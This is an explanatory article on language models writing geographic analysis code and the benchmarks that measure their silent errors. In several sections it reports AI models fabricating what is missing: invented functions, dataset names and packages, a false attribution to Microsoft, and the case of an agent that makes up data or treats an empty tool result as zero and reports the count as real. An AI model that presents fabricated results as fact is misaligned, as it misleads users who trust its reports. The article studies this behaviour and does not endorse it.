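# Language models that write geographic code without the data, and why they fabricate what is missing

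## What does a geographic task need that a language model lacks?

A geographic information system (GIS) is software for storing, analysing and mapping data tied to places on Earth. Analysts often control it with short programs, usually in Python, and large language models can now write these programs from requests in plain English. The example used throughout is an invented request to "count the schools within 500 metres of a hospital in this town".

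Answering the question requires two sets of records, one of the town's schools and one of its hospitals. Whoever writes the program has to know where the files are and what their columns mean, because a file of "education facilities" may well include nurseries and driving schools and distinguish them from other schools only by a category code. The program also depends on each file's coordinate system and on an operation that selects places by their distance from other places. Finally, someone needs a way to check the result.

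The wording of a request can also be ambiguous. "A hospital" could mean one particular hospital or any hospital, and "this town" refers to a town that the sentence doesn't name. *GISAgentBench* (Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains 349 analysis tasks drawn from questions on a forum for GIS practitioners, and it lists underspecified requests among the main difficulties. For example, someone who asks for the features inside a boundary has not said whether to include those that only touch it. The benchmark's experts tagged 180 of the 349 tasks with a boundary problem of this sort.

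### Layers, coordinates and distances

GIS software organises data in layers, each of which is one geographic dataset, such as roads or school locations. A layer is often a table in which each row has a position or shape, and the other columns hold attributes such as a school's name, type and number of pupils. QGIS's *Gentle GIS Introduction* (2026), the beginner's guide to a free GIS program, distinguishes vector data, which store points, lines and areas as coordinates, from raster data, which store a grid of values, as a satellite image does. The school request needs only vector layers, but one layer may store each hospital as a single point and another as the outline of its grounds. For a large hospital, 500 metres measured from the middle of the site covers a smaller area than 500 metres measured from its boundary.

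A coordinate reference system (CRS) defines what a pair of coordinates means on the ground, including its units. Geographic systems use degrees of longitude and latitude. Projected systems flatten part of the Earth's surface onto a plane and usually use metres. In QGIS's examples for South Africa, a position looks like 26.87, −31.91 in a geographic system and 415,000, 6,450,000 in a projected one. To find what lies within 500 metres of a feature, an analyst usually draws a buffer, a zone that extends a fixed distance around it. The software reads that distance in the layer's units, so 500 can mean 500 metres or 500 degrees. Many GIS programs convert layers to a common system for display, so two layers with different systems can line up on an analyst's screen even though a script that reads the same files still has to convert one of them.

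If the list of hospitals has only street addresses, the task also needs geocoding, which turns an address or place name into coordinates. A geocoding service looks up the recorded position of "14 Station Road", because no formula can calculate it from the address.

*GeoContra* (Xiao, Xiao and Zhang, 2026) represents a full specification of such a task as a tuple (*q*, *D*, *Y*, *C*, *M*⁺, *M*⁻). *q* is the request in ordinary language, *D* the datasets with their columns and coordinate systems, *Y* a description of the expected output, *C* the spatial constraints, *M*⁺ the methods that a correct solution should use, and *M*⁻ the shortcuts it must avoid. The benchmark includes tasks that count features inside a buffer, which are similar to the school request. The constraints on those tasks require a projected coordinate system, no negative counts, and one output row for every source feature,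 so a hospital with no school nearby has to stay in the table with a zero.

Those constraints also serve as checks on the answer, which helps because a bare count is hard to judge by eye. But a person who types the school request supplies little more than *q* and a hint of *M*⁺.

### Tool calls, payloads and agents

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it needs other software to reach a file or a map service. It uses that software through a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives it arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only writes the request; other software carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The content that the tool sends back is called the payload.

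*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) represents the sequence in symbols. Given a question *q*, standing instructions *s* and a set of available tools, the model chooses a tool τ and constructs a call *c*, and the tool returns a payload *z* = τ(*c*). The model then writes its answer *y* from *q*, *s*, *c* and *z*. The paper also defines a validity function, *V*, which equals 1 when the payload contains usable data for the question and 0 when it does not. A model can receive a payload without receiving evidence, since a tool can fail or return an empty list.

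Which files a tool can read depends on where it runs. Anthropic distinguishes tools that run in the user's own application from those that run on Anthropic's servers, such as web search and code execution. A model with a code tool that runs on those servers can run a script about the town's schools, but it can't read the town's files unless someone uploads them.

An agent is a language model that calls tools repeatedly to finish a task, with the result of each call added to the input for the next step. The agents that Pothuri and colleagues tested alternate between reasoning and tool calls until they declare the task complete or use up 50 calls. The reference solutions take 11.7 calls on average, so even a modest request becomes a chain of steps, each reading the file that the previous one wrote. *OGD4All* (2026), a system for questions about open government data, has its agent write and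 run pieces of Python instead of choosing from a list of operations. The agent stops when it calls a final-answer tool or, by default, after 20 steps.

### Four kinds of missing information

With only the sentence to go on, a model might answer the school request with a script like this one, which uses GeoPandas, a Python library for vector layers:

```python
import geopandas as gpd
schools = gpd.read_file("schools.shp")
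hospitals = gpd.read_file("hospitals.shp")
zone = hospitals.buffer(500).union_all()
print(schools.within(zone).sum())
```

It reads well, and with the right files it would work. It also rests on information of four different kinds.

One requirement is knowing the software's functions, for example that `buffer` and `within` exist and what they do. A model can remember this from training, because manuals and forum answers are public, but what it remembers may not match the installed software. GeoPandas added `union_all` in version 1.0, so code that calls it fails on older installations. *GISclaw* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which describes a GIS agent built on open-source libraries, reports that models often write code for ArcPy, which requires a licence for the commercial program ArcGIS, or import packages that nobody has installed. Such scripts fail even though the software they name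 exists. A model may also explain a method plausibly but carry it out wrongly, as *GIScience in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes of reprojection, the conversion of data from one coordinate system to another.

A geographic task also needs the particular dataset's path, columns and identifiers. A model that writes "schools.shp" without seeing the data is guessing the file name and assuming that the file contains only schools, and only this town's. Some column names cannot be guessed, such as Han and colleagues' example "ACSHHBPOV", which holds a poverty rate. A model may learn the layout of a much-used public dataset in training, but not that of a spreadsheet in a town hall, so these facts generally have to come from the file or the user. *Towards a Barrier-free GeoQA Portal* (2025) notes that GIS data tend to be scattered across sources, and that users typically have to download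 them and type in file paths or service addresses by hand. GISclaw's instructions require its agent to list the available files, then print the columns, coordinate system and sample rows, before writing any analysis.

Pothuri and colleagues, by contrast, moved every forum question onto new data and standardised the field names, because the original threads and their accepted answers might be in a model's training data. Otherwise, a model could reproduce an answer from its training data without doing the analysis.

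A language model has only some of the coordinates and boundaries that a geographic task needs. It can recall roughly where a large city or a famous hospital is. It is much less likely to recall the location of a primary school in a small town, and the school may have closed since training ended. Sethi and colleagues observe that a model can get information that changes after training or sits in private systems only through a tool. *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts errors in recalled geography into invented places or relations, omitted places, and confused attributes such as category or area. Omissions deserve more attention, because if a model lists the town's schools from memory and leaves out two, the count is wrong even though every school on the list is real.

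The last kind is access to the script's output, which includes the number it prints, any error messages or warnings, and the finished map. Nobody can recall this output from memory, because it does not exist until someone runs the script on the actual files.

### Writing the script and running it

Unlike an agent, a coding assistant doesn't receive the results of the code it writes. Someone else runs the script, and the output appears on that person's screen. A user on GIS Stack Exchange, a forum for practitioners, describes using GeoPandas to measure the areas of countries while the coordinates were in degrees. The library warned that the results were "likely incorrect". A warning doesn't stop the program, and a model that wrote such code would receive the warning only if the user pasted it into the conversation.

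In pilot experiments, Han and colleagues had models write scripts in a single pass. The models frequently produced valid Python that converted coordinates incorrectly or put the bands of a satellite image in the wrong order, and they could not correct these errors without feedback from execution. Han and colleagues therefore built an agent, which receives the error text and can try again.

This helps less when there is no visible error. A mismatch between coordinate systems can spoil every later distance, as Pothuri and colleagues point out, while the workflow still runs to completion. Even a visible error needs a diagnosis, and *GeoAgentBench* (2026) reports that existing spatial agents often struggle to diagnose mismatched coordinate systems or invalid shapes, though this is a judgement on earlier systems and not a measurement.

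An agent that can see its results may still have no data. If it runs the script above in an empty folder, the script stops at its second line with a message that "schools.shp" does not exist. The agent can then tell the user that the file is missing, or it can write a small file of made-up schools, run the script again and report a count.

### Fabrication and ordinary mistakes

The second course is fabrication, which means stating as fact a value, name or result that the model's inputs do not support. Much of the literature calls this hallucination or confabulation. Its counterpart is the honest failure report, a reply that gives no answer and truthfully states what was missing or failed.

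Sethi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a tool that returns the garbled string "#Zx!!" instead of a bank balance. A model that answers "$4,182.30" has fabricated, and so has one that reports "#Zx!!" as the balance. The honest reply is that the service returned an unreadable value. They also count it as fabrication when a model reads missing data as zero or "none". This is the error to watch for in counting tasks, because a model that receives an empty payload seems likely to answer "there are no schools within 500 metres of a hospital", which looks like an ordinary result.

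Plenty of wrong code involves no fabrication. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, propose testing for fabrication by asking whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without changing what it is grounded in. If a script buffers a hospital layer by 500 degrees, the error is ordinary, because the layer and the function both exist and one added line converts the coordinates. A call to `hospitals.count_nearby(schools)` fails the test, because GeoPandas has no such function and someone has to replace the call with something that exists. Invented coordinates for the hospital are worse in one respect, since the code runs without errors and a debugger has nothing to find.

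Some cases are hard to classify. When a model picks a real function that is wrong for the purpose, Dasu and colleagues call it an error if the function could meet some reading of the requirement, and a hallucination if the model claims behaviour that the function lacks. Correct guesses are also hard to classify. Studies of code generally count a function name against a model only if the function does not exist, which is fair, since models know functions by recalling them from training. File paths are different, because a model without the data can only be right about "schools.shp" by luck.

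Other papers define hallucination differently, and their figures vary with the definition. *CodeTD* (2026) counts any code that fails to solve the stated problem, whatever the cause, because it is meant to detect incorrect code before anyone runs it. The 500-degree buffer would count under that definition. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) includes invented libraries, functions and parameters, along with data types that contradict a library's definitions, but excludes syntax errors. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) extends the term to plausible code that relies on elements its context does not support, which includes guessed paths and column names. A good argument for the narrower definitions is that they keep hallucination distinct from other bugs. According to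 *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025), most kinds of bug in machine-written code also occur in code that people write, and hallucination is the one particularly relevant to machines.

The studies also disagree about how to treat caveats. Suppose a model writes that it has assumed a location for the hospital and that the user should check it. Sethi and colleagues classify a value with such a warning separately, as "hedged", and leave it out of their fabrication rate. Dasu and colleagues count ungrounded code as a hallucination even if the model's output first includes a warning that the task may be impossible. The two studies' percentages therefore cannot be compared without adjustment. Here, a clearly labelled placeholder does not count as a fabrication, because it is not presented as fact.

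The answer alone rarely shows which of these has happened. "Four schools" looks the same whether it came from the town's layers, came from a half-remembered list or was made up. *Toward Governance-Aware Autonomous GIS* (2026), a review of risks in this field, warns of fluent claims about road names, distances and neighbouring places that have no basis in the data the model queried. It argues that telling such claims apart from errors caused by calling the wrong tool requires a log of tool calls that records both what the model queried and what it reported.

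## How often does geographic code run and still give the wrong answer?

Suppose the town's staff put both layers in the folder under the names the script expects, and every row of "schools.shp" is a school in the town. Nothing is missing, so a model doesn't need to invent anything. How often models get the count right under these easy conditions is the baseline for judging what they do when something is missing.

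A faulty script may stop with an error message, so the user at least knows there is no answer. A script that is executable but wrong is more troublesome because it runs to the end and gives a result that doesn't match the actual geography.

### A buffer in degrees and a hospital in Antarctica

Suppose the town is near Boston, at 42° north, and both layers store positions in degrees. The script's `buffer(500)` then creates a zone with a radius of 500 degrees, which covers every school on Earth. The script would count every school in the file, so someone would probably notice the error.

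A smaller error is harder to spot. A model may correctly treat the layer as being in degrees but convert the distance instead of the coordinates. One degree of latitude spans about 111 kilometres, so 500 metres is 500 ÷ 111,000, or about 0.0045 degrees. `buffer(0.0045)` is therefore about right from north to south, but it falls short from east to west because lines of longitude converge towards the poles. At latitude φ, a degree of longitude covers only cos φ times as much ground as at the equator. The cosine of 42° is 0.743, so at that latitude 0.0045 degrees reaches only about 372 metres to the east or west.

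The zone on the ground is therefore an ellipse. Its area is π × 500 × 372, or about 584,000 square metres, compared with 785,000 for the intended circle. The script misses about a quarter of the area, and would miss about a quarter of the schools if they were evenly spread. It counts a school 450 metres north of the hospital but leaves out one 450 metres east. At 60° north, the same shortcut would miss half the area.

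GeoPandas warns about this only if it knows that the layer is in degrees, so a file that has lost the record of its coordinate system produces no warning. The proper repair is to convert both layers first:

```python
schools = schools.to_crs(26986)
hospitals = hospitals.to_crs(26986)
```

The number comes from EPSG, a public register of coordinate systems, and identifies a projected system for Massachusetts that uses metres. Using a projected system is not quite enough, because some use feet. EPSG:2263, a common choice for New York City, uses feet, so `buffer(500)` reaches only 152 metres and covers less than a tenth of the intended area, without a warning.

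The other classic error swaps the axes. People usually give latitude first, as in 42.36, −71.06 for Boston, but GeoPandas takes longitude (x) first. If a script passes the hospital's latitude first, the software puts the hospital at 42.36° east and 71.06° south, on the Antarctic ice sheet. Both numbers are still valid coordinates after the swap, so nothing raises an error, and the script reports that no schools lie within 500 metres. If the script swaps the schools' coordinates too, they move to Antarctica as well, and the count may well be above zero. A range check would catch the swap for a hospital in Tokyo, because its longitude of 139.7 cannot be a latitude.

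### Rejection rates among scripts that run

Early tests used small models and short functions. *Evaluation of Code LLMs on Geospatial Code Generation* (Gramacki, Martins and Szymański, 2024) tested seven models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 77 samples, made by varying the wording and data formats of 20 tasks. The best model, StarCoder2-7b, passed every test on 32.5% of the samples and at least one test on 37.7%. It scored 45.5% on single operations and 15.2% on tasks with several steps.

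The few samples that passed some tests and failed others show that incorrect code can return a correct value on a particular input. The paper's example of a generated solution, `building_gdf.area.mean()`, returns square metres, square feet or square degrees, depending on the layer it receives.

In May 2026, Xiao and colleagues reported results on a much larger set of 7,079 tasks in 15 areas of Greater Boston. They generated the tasks from templates and from OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain. The layers include schools and hospitals, and 42.5% of the tasks are counts inside a buffer. In the unaided condition, a model received the request, the file paths, a description of each layer's columns and the required output format, then wrote one script that it could not revise.

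DeepSeek-V4's scripts ran in 90.9% of cases and passed all the spatial checks in 47.6%. Kimi-K2.5's ran in 94.7% and passed in 57.7%. Of the scripts that ran, 48% of DeepSeek-V4's and 39% of Kimi-K2.5's failed at least one spatial check.

The same paper tested 11 other models on 300 tasks each. Only 33.3% of their scripts ran and 18.3% passed, so the checker rejected 45% of those that ran. The weaker models' code crashed far more often than DeepSeek-V4's, but the scripts that did run were about as likely to fail the checks.

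Some of the rejected results are absurd. DeepSeek-V4 wrote a script to calculate walking times to hospitals in Watertown, and it ran but reported negative times. These values might arise because programmers often use −1 to mean "no route found". Including them in an average would make the hospitals look closer than they are. In Somerville, Kimi-K2.5 had to find the walking paths that cross zones around water, but its script produced an output file without testing which paths and zones overlapped.

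On *UnivEARTH*, a benchmark that has models write code for Google's satellite data platform, Earth Engine, most errors were visible rather than silent. *GeoNatureAgent (GNA)* (2026) reports that 58% of the code failed and accuracy was only 33%.

### False alarms in the checker

Xiao and colleagues' system does not compare every output with a correct answer, so their figures depend on rules. The system checks the code for suspicious patterns, such as a distance measured before any recognised conversion of coordinates. It checks the output file for missing columns, lost rows, duplicate identifiers and impossible numbers. It also checks for the operation the task requires, such as a buffer in a buffer count. A script passes if it runs and breaks none of these rules.

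The pattern rules could well reject sound code. Xiao and colleagues describe them as "intentionally conservative", and a rule that checks for a recognised conversion may reject a correct one written in an unusual way. The rules for walking-time tasks sensibly forbid straight-line distances, since people walk along streets, but a script might also use a straight-line distance harmlessly, to match a hospital to the nearest street corner. The checker could also mark down the unaided models for using forbidden methods, even though they were never given the list.

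The paper gives no false-alarm rate, but its averages allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap between running and passing depends on the checker's reading of the code. DeepSeek-V4's scripts averaged 0.102 violations per task in the checks on execution and output. A crash counts as a violation, and 9.1% of the scripts crashed, which leaves about 0.011 violations per task for problems with the output files. At most about 1% of the scripts can therefore have failed because of their output files, or about 4% for Kimi-K2.5 by the same arithmetic. The gap is 43 percentage points for DeepSeek-V4 and 37 for Kimi-K2.5, so nearly all of it comes from what the checker found, or failed to find, in the code.

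The gap is still real. A script that buffers by 0.0045 degrees writes a file with the right columns and no negative counts, so you would find the problem only by reading the code. Xiao and colleagues say the most common numerical error in GIS is treating degrees as metres, though they don't count it separately. Even if half of all rejections were false alarms, of the scripts that run, about 24% of DeepSeek-V4's and 20% of Kimi-K2.5's would still be wrong.

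The checker also misses errors, since a script can use the required operation and still produce an implausible pattern on the map. The rejection rates are perhaps best read as the share of scripts that a careful colleague would want to look at again. (The paper's main proposal is to send the violations back to the model for repair, which is a remedy and not part of this baseline.)

### Comparison with exact answers

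Pothuri and colleagues avoid most of this uncertainty by comparing each output file with a reference file. Their August 2026 paper reports runs from July 2026 in which six models attempted the 349 forum tasks. Each model worked as an agent with the same 128 GIS tools, which the researchers had verified were enough for every task. A run succeeded only if its file had the right structure and coordinate system and every number was within a small tolerance of the reference value, generally 0.01%.

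| Model | Tasks solved | Tool calls that returned an error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 32.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-4.6-Opus | 29.5% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.5% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 17.8% | 12.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.3% | 9.5% |

No model solved as many as a third of the tasks, although fewer than one in twenty calls by the best four models returned an error. A user watching the log for errors would have had little reason to doubt most of the results.

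One task, similar to the school request, is to count the destinations within one mile of each of a set of points in Colorado. All six models got it right, but the prompt also included the length of the mile in metres, a rule that destinations exactly on the boundary count, and the projected coordinate system to measure in. Someone asking about schools and hospitals would normally give only the distance.

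In a harder task, the agent had to draw 1,000-metre circles around hospitals in the San Francisco Bay Area and keep only the part of each circle nearer to its hospital than to any other. Gemini-3.1-Pro finished in nine calls without an error but delivered the wrong shapes, and only Claude-4.6-Opus solved the task. Another task was to turn a land-cover image of part of the Netherlands into polygons. Claude-4.6-Opus made a single call and submitted the result in degrees instead of the required metres. All six models failed this task, each with at most one tool error.

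The scoring rejects some defensible answers. One task asks for a point inside each neighbourhood of the Bay Area. DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked its points before converting the coordinates, while the reference solution picked them afterwards. Both sets lie inside the right neighbourhoods, but the points differ, so the run failed with no partial credit.

Pothuri and colleagues also report a closeness score from 0 to 1 that gives partial credit. The models averaged between 0.38 and 0.66, so much of the failed work was partly usable. Whether that helps depends on the question, since a small error may not matter in a table of land areas, but a count of three schools is wrong if there are four.

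The reference solutions also came from a model, Claude Fable 5, which was not among the six and which had direct access to the data and could run its own Python. Automatic checks removed malformed steps, and three GIS experts among the authors then traced the solutions by hand. They found some that ran cleanly and produced plausible files but measured distances in degrees or calculated slopes from unprojected elevation data. Others relied on a column that no earlier step had created, which filled the result with zeros or blanks. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, but it shows that a newer model with better access to the data still made errors like the 0.0045-degree one, and that the automatic checks missed them.

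### Where the chains break

Pothuri and colleagues sorted the diagnostic notes on 1,381 unsuccessful runs by what went wrong. A run could have more than one label.

| What went wrong | Share of unsuccessful runs |
|---|---|
| A required operation was missing | 28.3% |
| Operations came in the wrong order | 18.4% |
| The agent repeated or undid steps | 14.4% |
| All operations present, cause not visible | 14.1% |
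| Every model failed the task in the same way | 13.8% |
| The agent chose the wrong tool | 13.4% |
| No output file | 9.9% |
| Wrong parameter or formula | 7.8% |
| The agent did not recover from a tool failure | 3.4% |
| Mishandled row identifiers | 2.8% |
| Missing or faulty coordinate conversion | 2.8% |
| Premature or unsorted output | 1.9% |
| Notes that fitted no category | 16.8% |

Runs that produced no output file or ended in an unrecovered tool failure make up at most 13.3% of the total. Even if all the unclassified runs were counted with them, about 70% of the unsuccessful runs would still have delivered a file. In a typical wrong run, each call worked but the plan was faulty, for instance because the agent calculated slopes from an elevation grid before changing the grid's resolution.

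The figure for coordinate conversion looks surprisingly low and is probably an undercount, because an agent that forgets to convert a layer has also left out a required operation, and the error may be counted as an omission instead. Pothuri and colleagues take the tasks that every model failed as a sign of a problem with the task rather than the agents, which is another reason to think the success rates slightly understate how well the agents did.

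In *GeoAgentBench*, the weak point is the values that agents enter, such as a coordinate-system code or a distance, rather than their choice of tools. The benchmark has 53 tasks and 117 tools, and it scores the two skills separately. The best plain agent scored 82.5% for choosing tools but only 43.0% for getting the values right. (The paper attributes the 43.0% to Gemini-2.5-Flash in its text and to Gemini-1.5 in its tables, so it is unclear which model produced it.) Agents that wrote out their reasoning between calls and reacted to the results reached at most 54.2% for values. Agents that planned every step in advance and could not adjust the plan did worst, scoring below 4 out of 100 for their finished maps.

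Wrong values are a minor cause of failure in Pothuri and colleagues' benchmark but a major one in *GeoAgentBench*. The prompts probably explain much of the difference. The tasks that Pothuri and colleagues print in full state the distances and coordinate systems, while *GeoAgentBench* is designed to test whether a model can infer them.

In one task from Han and colleagues, models had to map the areas that a town's fire stations leave uncovered, which required them to infer how far each station's coverage extends. The reference solution gives each station a radius of 2,500 metres, based on standards for response times. The models chose radii between 500 and 1,000 metres, and their uncovered areas came out three to five times too large. No layer in the folder contained the right radius. A complete set of files can therefore lack information that the answer depends on, and the map will look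 finished even so.

In the same study, GPT-5.4 completed all 50 tasks in each of three rounds, but its outputs scored only 0.562 out of 1 for accuracy. Part of the gap comes from how maps were graded, since a missing legend or an odd choice of colours could lower a run's score sharply. Geographic errors also lowered scores. In a flood analysis, the data used the Dutch national coordinate system, but several models wrote EPSG:4326, the code for coordinates in degrees, into their scripts. As a result, the layers barely overlapped and the map was nearly blank. A user might suspect an error on seeing a blank map, but in a counting task the same mistake would give a zero, which is easier to take for a real answer.

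Tools can also introduce silent errors. One of Han and colleagues' helper functions returned a satellite image in the wrong shape, so code meant to select a colour band selected a row of pixels instead. GPT-5.4 detected that the values were wrong but failed to find the cause in 35 rounds. After the researchers repaired the function, the model finished the task in three rounds.

### Which pitfalls cost the most

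Averaged over the six models, the success rate on the forum tasks was 23.8%. It was 15.2% on the 113 tasks that experts tagged as having faulty geometry, such as overlapping land parcels or outlines that cross themselves. The rate on all the other tasks works out at about 28%, almost twice as high.

Coordinate systems matter less than the worked example might suggest. The success rate was 22.0% on the 244 tasks tagged for them and about 28% on the rest, although Pothuri and colleagues count them among the most damaging pitfalls. Tasks with gaps in their raster data had a roughly average success rate of 24.1%. The rate was slightly above average, at around 27%, for tasks with ambiguous boundaries or mixed units, perhaps because the prompts spell out many of these details.

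A task can carry several tags, and tasks with faulty geometry may be harder for other reasons, so these differences don't isolate the effect of any one pitfall. The models also had only one attempt at each task. Han and colleagues, who repeated every run three times, saw DeepSeek-V3.2 score 1, 3 and 5 out of 5 on the same task under identical settings. Small differences between models or pitfalls in a single set of runs may therefore be due to chance.

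### Newer models and better tools

The 32.7% figure is for July 2026. Successors to all three commercial models in that test have since come out, so the figure can't be taken as the current limit. Pothuri and colleagues plan to test new models as they appear.

*Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent* (October 2026) reports results for a newer model, though on different tasks. It compares the same model working alone, with basic tools, with specialised geospatial tools, and with those tools plus a planning stage. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the specialised tools raised the score on the GeoExpertQueries question set from 3 to 52. Across the tests, the specialised tools raised scores more than the planning stage did.

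This seems to conflict with the forum benchmark, where every model had ample tools and planning was the main difficulty. The results probably differ because Google's tools also supply data that a model can't get on its own, including map records, satellite products, and weather and flood forecasts. In the forum benchmark, the files were already in the folder, so the models had only to choose the right operations and put them in order.

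## What do models invent when they lack documentation, coordinates or data?

The agents in the forum benchmark had complete files and working tools, so most of their errors were in method. A model that lacks documentation, coordinates or data has to either stop or invent what is missing. An invented function name usually crashes the script. An invented coordinate causes no crash, and a sound analysis of an invented dataset can still produce a finished map.

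### Function and dataset names

Scripts for Google Earth Engine depend on a large catalogue of identifiers that look regular but are hard to guess. The catalogue lists surface measurements from the Landsat 8 satellite as `LANDSAT/LC08/C02/T1_L2`. The name was `LANDSAT/LC08/C01/T1_SR` in an earlier edition. A model that mixes up the two might write `LANDSAT/LC08/C02/T1_SR`, which looks valid but doesn't exist. Errors in band names can be harder to notice. `SR_B4` is red light in the Landsat 8 data but near-infrared in the Landsat 7 data, so a model that carries the name over from one to the other selects a band that exists but gets the wrong result.

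*AutoGEEval* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 1,325 small Earth Engine tasks, each built around a single function. The model receives the function's declaration and writes the code. A program then supplies the inputs, runs the code and compares the output with the expected answer. DeepSeek-V3 did best on first attempts, with 71.6% correct, while GPT-4o got 59.0%.

What the benchmark calls parameter errors made up most of each model's failures, from 56% for Gemini-2.0-pro to 86% for QwQ-32B. These errors include messages that an object "has no attribute" of some name or that something was "not found". An invented function or dataset would produce such messages. The category also includes calls that leave out a required argument, so the percentages are an upper limit on visible inventions. As a share of all first attempts rather than of failures, parameter errors come to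 roughly 21% for DeepSeek-V3, if first attempts fail in the same ways as later ones.

Repeated attempts helped only a little. DeepSeek-V3 solved 76.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts and failed the rest every time. Wu and colleagues treat variation between attempts as a sign of hallucination, but a model can also be consistently wrong about a name it never learned.

Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *GeoJSEval*, ran a similar test on five JavaScript libraries for web maps and spatial analysis, with 432 tasks and 18 models. Here the failures look quite different, even for the same models:

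| Model | Name or parameter errors, Earth Engine | Name or parameter errors, JavaScript | Wrong answers, Earth Engine | Wrong answers, JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.8% | 17.4% | 26.3% | 72.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.0% | 11.8% | 14.6% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 78.5% | 9.5% | 18.7% | 65.8% |
| Code Llama-7B | 80.0% | 9.4% | 18.5% | 50.3% |

Across the 18 models, calls to functions or properties that don't exist and arguments of the wrong type or number together caused between 6.5% and 17.4% of each model's JavaScript failures. Code that ran but returned the wrong answer caused between 46% and 78%.

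Part of the difference is that the JavaScript libraries have no catalogue of satellite datasets to misremember. The language itself probably accounts for some of it too. Suppose a model uses Turf, one of the five libraries, to draw the zone around the hospital:

```javascript
turf.buffer(hospital, 500, { unit: "meters" })
```

The option is really called `units`. Turf ignores the unrecognised option and uses its default, so the zone reaches 500 kilometres. A benchmark would record this as a wrong answer, even though the model invented a parameter name. The 6.5% to 17.4% may therefore leave out some inventions and include calls that only got a type wrong.

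Average accuracy also varied by library, from 84% for Leaflet, which displays maps, to 57% for Geolib, which calculates distances and angles. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the harder spatial logic in Geolib. Leaflet's far wider use may also contribute, because it gives models more examples to learn from.

### Knowing a name and using it

*Can large language models generate geospatial code?* (Hou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) helps to separate knowledge of names from skill at programming. It proposes an evaluation framework, GeoCode-Eval, which includes multiple-choice and true-or-false questions about mapping platforms. GPT-4 correctly answered 94% of the questions about the platforms in general and 74% of those about their functions, but only 43% of those about their built-in datasets. Models that specialise in code averaged 20.5% on the datasets.

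The paper compares that last figure with the 25% expected from guessing. But a quarter of the dataset questions were true-or-false, so guessing should get about 31%, and even GPT-4 scored only 12 points above that. Taking a majority vote over five answers raised GPT-4's score by less than one point. Voting can correct occasional errors, but it doesn't help when the model can't tell the datasets apart.

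In *GeoCode-GPT*, the same group (Hou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) then tried to supply the missing knowledge by training Code Llama-7B on about 275,000 geospatial scripts, 10,000 function descriptions and 853 dataset descriptions. (The paper also uses the name GeoCode-Eval, for a new set of questions.) The model's score on dataset questions rose from 28% to 79%, and the share of its scripts that ran rose from 30% to 50%, close to GPT-4's 53%.

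The large gain in recall is partly expected, since the researchers generated some of the questions from the training material. The gain in working code is smaller on AutoGEEval, where GeoCode-GPT got 58.6% of first attempts right and Code Llama, without the extra training, got 57.0%. Parameter errors still caused 77% of GeoCode-GPT's failures. On GeoJSEval, it scored 38.5%, below Code Llama's 43.2%, perhaps because so much of its training came from Earth Engine. Picking the right dataset from four options is evidently easier than producing its exact name while writing a script.

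All the models in these four studies date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones very likely get more names right, so these rates are probably out of date. The difficulty with exact identifiers is more likely to last, because catalogues change after a model's training ends.

### An invented package

A model's inventions can be more convincing than error categories suggest. Dasu and colleagues give a well-documented example from general programming, not mapping. They asked models for help with `dotenv-vault-lite`, supposedly a package for loading settings from a file. The package doesn't exist in npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. DeepSeek-V3.2 nevertheless supplied an installation command, a usage example, a list of configuration options and a security tip. Of the 17 models, 16 responded as if the package existed.

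The user supplied the false name here, so the test mostly shows how readily a model elaborates on someone else's mistake. But the model invented the options and the usage example. In another case, MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest hallucination rate in the study, described a non-existent package, `@secure-io/sanitize`, as a Microsoft product. The false attribution makes the error worse because a developer who trusts Microsoft has less reason to check the package.

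An invented package can be dangerous, whereas an invented function is mostly a nuisance. Anyone can register an unused package name, so an attacker can upload malicious code under the invented name, and a developer who then runs the installation command will install it. A mapping script that begins by installing packages carries the same risk.

### Places recalled from memory

*Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* measures how well models recognise real places. The researchers built a database of places and roads from OpenStreetMap and from Foursquare, a company that publishes lists of businesses and other venues. They used it to generate 2,100 multiple-choice questions for each city. One question asks which place is in Beijing and gives three options: the Silver Spoon Cafe, Haidian Library or neither. The library is real, but another language model invented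 the cafe, and the researchers checked that it wasn't in their database. Choosing the cafe counts as fabrication, and choosing neither counts as omission, because it rejects a real place.

Gemini-2.0-flash scored 50.3% on Beijing, the highest of about 20 models, compared with 35.5% for random guessing. GPT-4o scored 43.7%, while Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B did worse than chance. Omissions were more common than the researchers expected, and they concluded that the main problem is missing knowledge rather than a tendency to invent places. The Llama models were an exception. They had a marked tendency to accept invented places, though it weakened as the models got larger.

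I would be a mistake to read these scores as the rate at which models make up places.

The models only had to recognise a name and could answer "none of the other options", which isn't possible for a model writing its own list of schools. The answer key is also incomplete, since a small cafe can exist without appearing in either source.

### Do obscure places fare worse?

The paper also tested seven models on three less prominent cities: Cairo, Kabul, and Sucre in Bolivia. It reports that models hallucinate more about such places. Averaging its results over the seven models gives a less tidy picture:

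| City | Average score | Random guessing | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 46.2% | 34.4% | 11.8 |
| Sucre | 42.3% | 34.7% | 7.6 |
| Kabul | 40.5% | 33.6% | 6.9 |
| Beijing | 42.0% | 35.5% | 6.5 |
| Cairo | 40.3% | 36.9% | 3.4 |
| London | 39.6% | 36.9% | 2.7 |

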